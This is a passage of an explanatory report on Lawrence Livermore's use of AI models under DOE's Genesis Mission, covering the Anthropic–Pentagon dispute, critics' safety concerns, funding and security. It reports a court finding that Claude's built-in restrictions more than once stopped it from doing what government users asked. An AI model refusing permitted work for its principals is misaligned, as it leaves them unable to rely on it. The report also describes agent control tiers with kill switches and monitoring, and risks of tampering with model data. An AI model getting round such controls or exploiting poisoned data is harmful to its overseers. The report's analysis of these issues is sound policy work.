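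Anthropic's published case for the classifier partly answers Khlaaf's objection. The company worries about what more capable models could do, and nuclear physics has both peaceful and military uses. A model might therefore help someone build a weapon by reasoning from open science, without having seen a secret. The classifier could also alert Anthropic to someone who is trying to build a weapon, even if Claude's answers are useless to them. The objection is stronger against the idea that the classifier has prevented a real danger. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing how much Claude helped NNSA's testers during their year of attacks, and neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published those results.

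### The dispute over Anthropic

Seven months after Livermore gave Claude to its whole staff, the government tried to remove Anthropic from its systems. The dispute began with the Pentagon, where Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Neither limit affects the work at Livermore that Anthropic had described.

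*Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) describes the positions of Anthropic and the Pentagon on using AI for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that nobody would clearly be accountable for their decisions, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a new scale. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered that federal law already restricts these uses and that at some point people have to trust the military. The Pentagon offered to acknowledge the restrictions in writing, but Anthropic thought the wording left loopholes.

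On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally used for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. In March the Justice Department told a court that Anthropic's terms of service had become unacceptable to the whole executive branch, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026).

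Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* named Livermore among the users affected. Livermore's position was unusually unclear because a contractor runs the laboratory, and officials elsewhere did not know whether the order covered contractors' own use of Claude. The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) reported that the Department of Health and Human Services cut off access within hours and that staff lost chats and code. DOE was slower. An NNSA spokesperson quoted in Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) said the department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology. DOE gave The Hill the same answer on 17 March.

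Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She called the Pentagon's move "illegal and baseless", as quoted in *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (Deutscher, 2026). The Pentagon had alleged that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude after installing it on national security systems, but officials conceded during the case that the company had no such access. Lin also found that the penalties rested mainly on the company's criticism of the administration.

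Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other law, a 2018 act on procurement security. The majority cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over an overseas military operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Two of the three judges held that these concerns justified the exclusion, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's opinions.

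That reasoning is relevant to Livermore, although the laboratory was not part of the case. One restriction the court mentions is against making nuclear weapons, which Livermore designs. Claude could refuse to help a weapons designer there even if the laboratory's contract allows the work, unless Anthropic supplies a version with different limits.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

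The Pentagon's exclusion remains in force for now. It covers the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work on them, so it should not apply to Livermore's work for NNSA, though it could apply to any work the laboratory does for the military. Whether the laboratory can use Claude for its other work depends on the president's directive and on DOE's review, which has no publicly known outcome. It is therefore unclear whether Livermore's staff can use Claude today.

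Livermore was probably less exposed to interruptions than an agency with a single supplier. It could also use OpenAI's models on Venado, and MADA ran on OpenAI models too. Bremer's design for the platform includes models in the cloud and on the laboratories' own computers, with standard connections to both. But a laboratory that relied on the latest models could still have had trouble with Anthropic and OpenAI at once. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models over a cybersecurity concern, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone until about the end of the month. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) adds that OpenAI was limiting its own new model to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

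### Prices, usage and data

The announcements are good evidence of who agreed to work together, when, and on which product, but not of how much Livermore uses the models. Claude was available to about 10,000 staff, but Anthropic did not say how many used it regularly. It also did not publish a price or an example of a result that Livermore's scientists reached faster with Claude.

The contracts would fill some of these gaps. They should set the price, the permitted uses, and what happens to the laboratory's files if either side ends the deal, which staff at the health department learned too late. But they would not show whether the research improved. Livermore would have to publish usage records and compare projects with and without the models to show that.

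The contracts should also settle whether OpenAI and Anthropic may train their models on what Livermore's staff type in or on the results they get back. Neither company addressed this in its announcements. The companies gain mainly feedback, revenue and prestige unless they may train on this data, in which case the data is part of their compensation and the public has no way to know how much they receive.

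## Outside commentary on security and oversight

The most detailed criticism of Livermore's part in the mission comes from Tri-Valley CAREs, the local group that campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work. Most of its claims combine a documented DOE plan to use AI for some task in the weapons complex with a forecast that the AI could cause harm. The group does not cite any case of AI having already caused harm at Livermore.

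### Tri-Valley CAREs' claims and the replies

The group begins with safety reviews, in which staff work out what could go wrong in a job and what protection workers need. An AI tool might rely on outdated records or present its conclusions with too much certainty, and workers could then start a job without the right equipment. DOE plans to use AI in these reviews. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that the outlines of the mission's challenges include AI for safety planning at high-hazard facilities, with aims such as "removing red tape". The article does not tie the plan specifically to Livermore.

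Lori Diachin, principal deputy for computing at Livermore, also acknowledges that AI makes mistakes. *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*, the laboratory's summary of a podcast episode, quotes her as saying "You can't necessarily trust what's coming out of an AI model" and "the buck has to stop with the human". She was talking about AI in general, not responding to Tri-Valley CAREs. Besides having a person read the output, the group wants rules on when staff may use AI, independent checks, and accountability when AI-assisted advice is wrong. The request is reasonable because a reviewer who sees mostly correct summaries may stop checking them closely.

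The group also expects pressure to run experiments faster than a facility can safely support. Software that schedules work for speed could fail to account for maintenance, staffing or waste handling. One of the mission's challenges calls for a system that schedules experiments and steers them in real time, although Scientific American's example of a site for such experiments is an X-ray facility at Los Alamos. Rob Neely, who heads weapons simulation and computing at Livermore, says on the podcast that AI is "not going to necessarily replace the way that we've done science", which addresses methods rather than pace. He also calls the mission "a great accelerant", so he and the group agree that work will speed up.

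A related worry is that AI used in emergency planning might underestimate a release of dangerous material or misread a change in the wind. Livermore does this kind of work, and Anthropic named the laboratory's release-prediction centre in its list of uses of Claude, but nothing public indicates that Claude makes the predictions.

The group's broadest claim is that weapons work will speed up while public review stays slow. One recent case supports the point about slow review. In September 2024 a court ruled that NNSA had not properly assessed the environmental effects of its plans to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. NNSA has two and a half years to complete a new review, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). Aires Tide took five months, though a single test vehicle is much simpler than a pit programme.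 The case also shows that public review can still restrain weapons work, since NNSA faces significant restrictions at its Savannah River pit plant until the review is finished.

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, is less alarmed. He told Scientific American that AI is "just another way of doing computers", which weapons designers have used for decades, and that nobody is proposing to let AI launch an attack. But he shares the worry about overconfidence and warns that many people treat AI as an oracle.

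Tri-Valley CAREs points out that Livermore's announcement of its ten projects omits their funding, the facilities they will use, and their effect on power, water and waste. The group also wants to know which companies are involved and whether the projects have links to classified programmes. Livermore does not appear to have answered these questions publicly.

*Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Phase I awards range from $500,000 to $750,000. Livermore's ten projects should therefore cost DOE roughly $5 million to $7.5 million, which would pay for staff and computing time but not much construction. DOE is also putting its new AI computers at other laboratories, so these ten projects probably add little to Livermore's use of power and water. Phase II awards or NNSA's own spending could add much more.

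The group's argument that most of Livermore's AI work must relate to weapons because most of its budget does is weak, since none of the ten projects is described that way. The group argues more convincingly that civilian projects can strengthen the staff, models and facilities that weapons work uses. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law & AI, who once worked at Livermore, makes a similar point in Scientific American, saying that a particle accelerator can also reveal how particles behave inside a weapon.

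### The working group's advice on agents

The closest thing to a detailed answer on safety comes from the Genesis Mission Agents Working Meeting, a group within the mission. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory include its six recommendations for people who build agents. The main one is to give an agent as little autonomy as the work needs, and to allow more only after the agent has proved reliable. The group sorts work into four levels:

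| Level | Typical work | Minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory analysis | Literature searches, coding help, hypotheses | Activity log, spending cap, list of permitted tools; human review is optional |
| 2. Supervised workflow | Simulation campaigns in which the path is uncertain | Review of the plan, checkpoints, approval for costly steps |
| 3. Validated, repeatable workflow | Repeated analyses, benchmarks | Fixed software versions, tests after each change, signed outputs |
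| 4. Facility or safety-relevant work | Instruments, scarce resources, regulated or physical systems | Fixed protocol, minimum access rights, independent monitoring, kill switch |

The group also wants a record of every serious run, including the agent's plan, the tools it used, its errors, and each time a person approved, corrected or vetoed a step. Investigators could use the record to work out why something went wrong, though the slides include nothing about public access.

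The recommendations are advice, and the slides do not cite a DOE order that adopts them or a penalty for ignoring them. The slides also do not specify who sets an agent's level, and a team in a hurry has a reason to choose a low one.

The recommendations only partly address Tri-Valley CAREs' concern about safety reviews. Such a review would presumably count as level 4, but the controls at that level are designed for machines. A kill switch, for example, can't correct a wrong sentence in a safety document. Level 4 also does not list human approval, possibly on the assumption that people approve a fixed protocol before it runs.

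### Theft, leaks and tampering

The platform must follow classification and cybersecurity rules, but combining classified data, open data, companies' models and many users creates problems that are harder to solve than protecting each separately.

The simplest security risk is theft. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a set of numbers that a thief can copy. Someone who stole a model trained on years of laboratory results could get much of the value of those results without stealing them. Nimitz Tech's (2025) summary of a December 2025 House hearing lists the theft of intellectual property and the reverse-engineering of sensitive data or models among the concerns.

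Secrets can also leak when someone combines harmless information. A purchase order, a test schedule and a published property of a material might each be unclassified but together point to a particular weapon component. An agent that can read a whole collection of documents can find such combinations much faster.

At the December hearing, Gil said that DOE would treat AI models like the data they contain, MeriTalk reported. DOE could share a model trained on public data, but it would not export to private companies a model that incorporates classified information. The mission would also use separate models for different fields, which should limit what any one leak exposes. Gil's rule works well for correctly labeled data. It works less well when unclassified files reveal a secret in combination, because a model trained only on those files could count as unclassified even if it could piece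 the secret together.

An attacker could also tamper with data or a model. In a closed loop, a false measurement would enter the shared data store and alter the model's next prediction and the next design, so the error could spread before anyone noticed. One defence is a record of where each dataset came from and who changed it. DOE still treats this as a research subject, and one of the 21 topics in its 2026 call for applications covers the security of model weights, data histories and the decisions of automated laboratories. DOE is therefore opening the platform to hundreds of teams while some of the research on protecting it is only beginning.

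### Audits, hearings and independent analyses

Neither the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, nor DOE's Inspector General appears to have published an audit of the mission. Most independent work covers the mission or DOE as a whole, and very little examines Livermore.

The DOE Office of Inspector General published its annual list of management challenges three weeks after the mission began. Several findings matter for both the mission and Livermore, although the list names neither. DOE needed a comprehensive framework for governing AI, and officials said they were developing a strategy and compliance plan. DOE also had no central structure for overseeing cybersecurity risks across the department. Various contractors were still measuring their security against outdated standards, although DOE's directives required the latest ones. Some sites took instructions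 from the local federal office but not from DOE's chief information officer.

Livermore also has a contractor and a local federal office, but the Inspector General did not name the sites, so Livermore may not have the same faults. The findings suggest that making the working group's advice binding would not be enough without enforcement. Enforcement may have become harder because DOE lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025.

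Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, point to legal gaps in the mission, including who could use the platform and how DOE would vet them, which the order left open. They are also concerned about research that could be misused, especially in biology, where the government had withdrawn its policy on dangerous pathogen research and not yet replaced it. Federal rules can cover federally funded work, but it is less clear whether they apply when a private scientist uses a federal model but runs the experiments elsewhere.

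Congress has directed most of its questions to DOE's leaders. In December 2025 Gil testified to the House science committee while all 17 laboratory directors sat in the audience, FedScoop reported. Members asked about data privacy, the choice of companies and the effect of data centres on electricity bills.

At a second hearing, in June 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, objected that DOE had merged six scientific advisory committees into one and asked how it would divide its money between types of fusion research without them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright answered that DOE hears about fusion from scientists in its laboratories, universities and companies. *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Foster replied that DOE seemed to announce projects "without the independent set of eyes". The scientists Wright mentioned can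 give useful advice, but many of them could also receive the mission's money.

### The dispute over research funds

At the same hearing, Foster criticised the mission as a "Genesis tax" on DOE's other research. Wright answered that the mission takes no money from the Office of Science's programmes because the AI tools apply to every field.

*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank IFP from before the July awards, has the most useful funding figures. DOE had awarded $320 million for the platform and planned another $294 million for research teams. A 2025 budget law had supplied $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for NNSA. Even if all $265 million went to these awards, at least $349 million had to come from elsewhere. IFP writes that most of the money comes from DOE's regular budget, including ongoing work that the Office of Science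 already funded, or from laboratory-directed research funds, which laboratories spend on projects they choose.

The White House's 2027 budget request strengthened the suspicion. It proposed cutting Basic Energy Sciences by 20%, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and biological and environmental research by 54%. Wright defended the larger cut as moving money to "where it will make the most impact," citing the mission's promised improvements in hurricane tracking as an example. Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026) reports that Gil had also defended the proposed science cuts in April, while saying that the mission's own budget would grow.

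According to Zhang, in November 2026 Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Gil and Foster may both be right, depending on what counts as diverting. If DOE spends a physics budget on AI projects in physics, no money leaves the physics programme, but physicists who do not use AI have less of it to compete for. DOE could settle much of the argument by publishing what each programme spent on other research before and after the mission began.

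GAO found in June that DOE's reported 2025 funding did not fully match what Congress had approved, with money shifted from wind and solar to water and geothermal energy. The finding is a reason to check DOE's accounts but not evidence about the Genesis Mission. Livermore has less at stake than most laboratories because NNSA pays for most of its work, though any loss of laboratory-directed funds would affect its scientists directly.

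### The case for moving quickly

The mission's supporters argue that delay is the bigger danger. They say AI can shorten research in many fields, a claim that the SCAC Genesis Mission Subcommittee (2026), a group of DOE science advisers, endorsed in July. Babin (2025), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*, adds that connecting the laboratories will produce new data to train better models. If those models improve experiments, an early lead could grow, and a country that starts late might never catch up. Gil warned at an event in April that China could achieve a "strategic surprise" from which the United States could not recover.

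The argument is particularly strong for Livermore, because private companies cannot run the simulations and experiments that stockpile stewardship depends on. IFP, which criticizes the mission's 26 separate goals, says the government can contribute to classified research in ways that industry cannot. In an earlier example of Livermore's work, its researchers used AI and simulation during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up the development and testing of possible antibody treatments.

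Some Democrats also support the mission. The Biden administration planned a similar programme, and Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat who criticised the research cuts, said the mission could double American research productivity. Wilkinson reports that companies and other partners have raised their commitments to $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most widely through its research and industry, rather than to the winner of a race to a single breakthrough. Part of the mission fits that view, since Gil wants to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI. But cuts elsewhere would work against that spread. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the mission's awards but worried about a proposed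 55% cut to the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research at universities.

Competition with China is also a reason to improve security. If China stole a model trained on American laboratory data, it would gain some of the advantage the mission is meant to create. A faster programme would increase the amount China could steal.

### What outsiders can check

Outside critics can compare DOE's plans with its budgets, contracts and environmental reviews. Tri-Valley CAREs relies on documents such as safety analyses, clean-up reports and meeting minutes. It expects AI to make these less informative because more of the reasoning behind them will depend on classified data and company software. A published safety analysis might give a conclusion without the model output that led to it.

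Livermore could answer some of the group's questions without revealing any secrets. It could publish the cost of each unclassified project, the companies involved, the site's total power and water use, and its rules on when staff may use AI in safety reviews.

Answering other questions requires a security clearance. Outsiders cannot measure how often a model makes mistakes on weapons data, or tell whether a classified experiment went ahead too soon. They might not hear about an accident or a theft either, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that the work is safe. The Inspector General or a congressional committee could examine the classified records and publish a summary of the findings.
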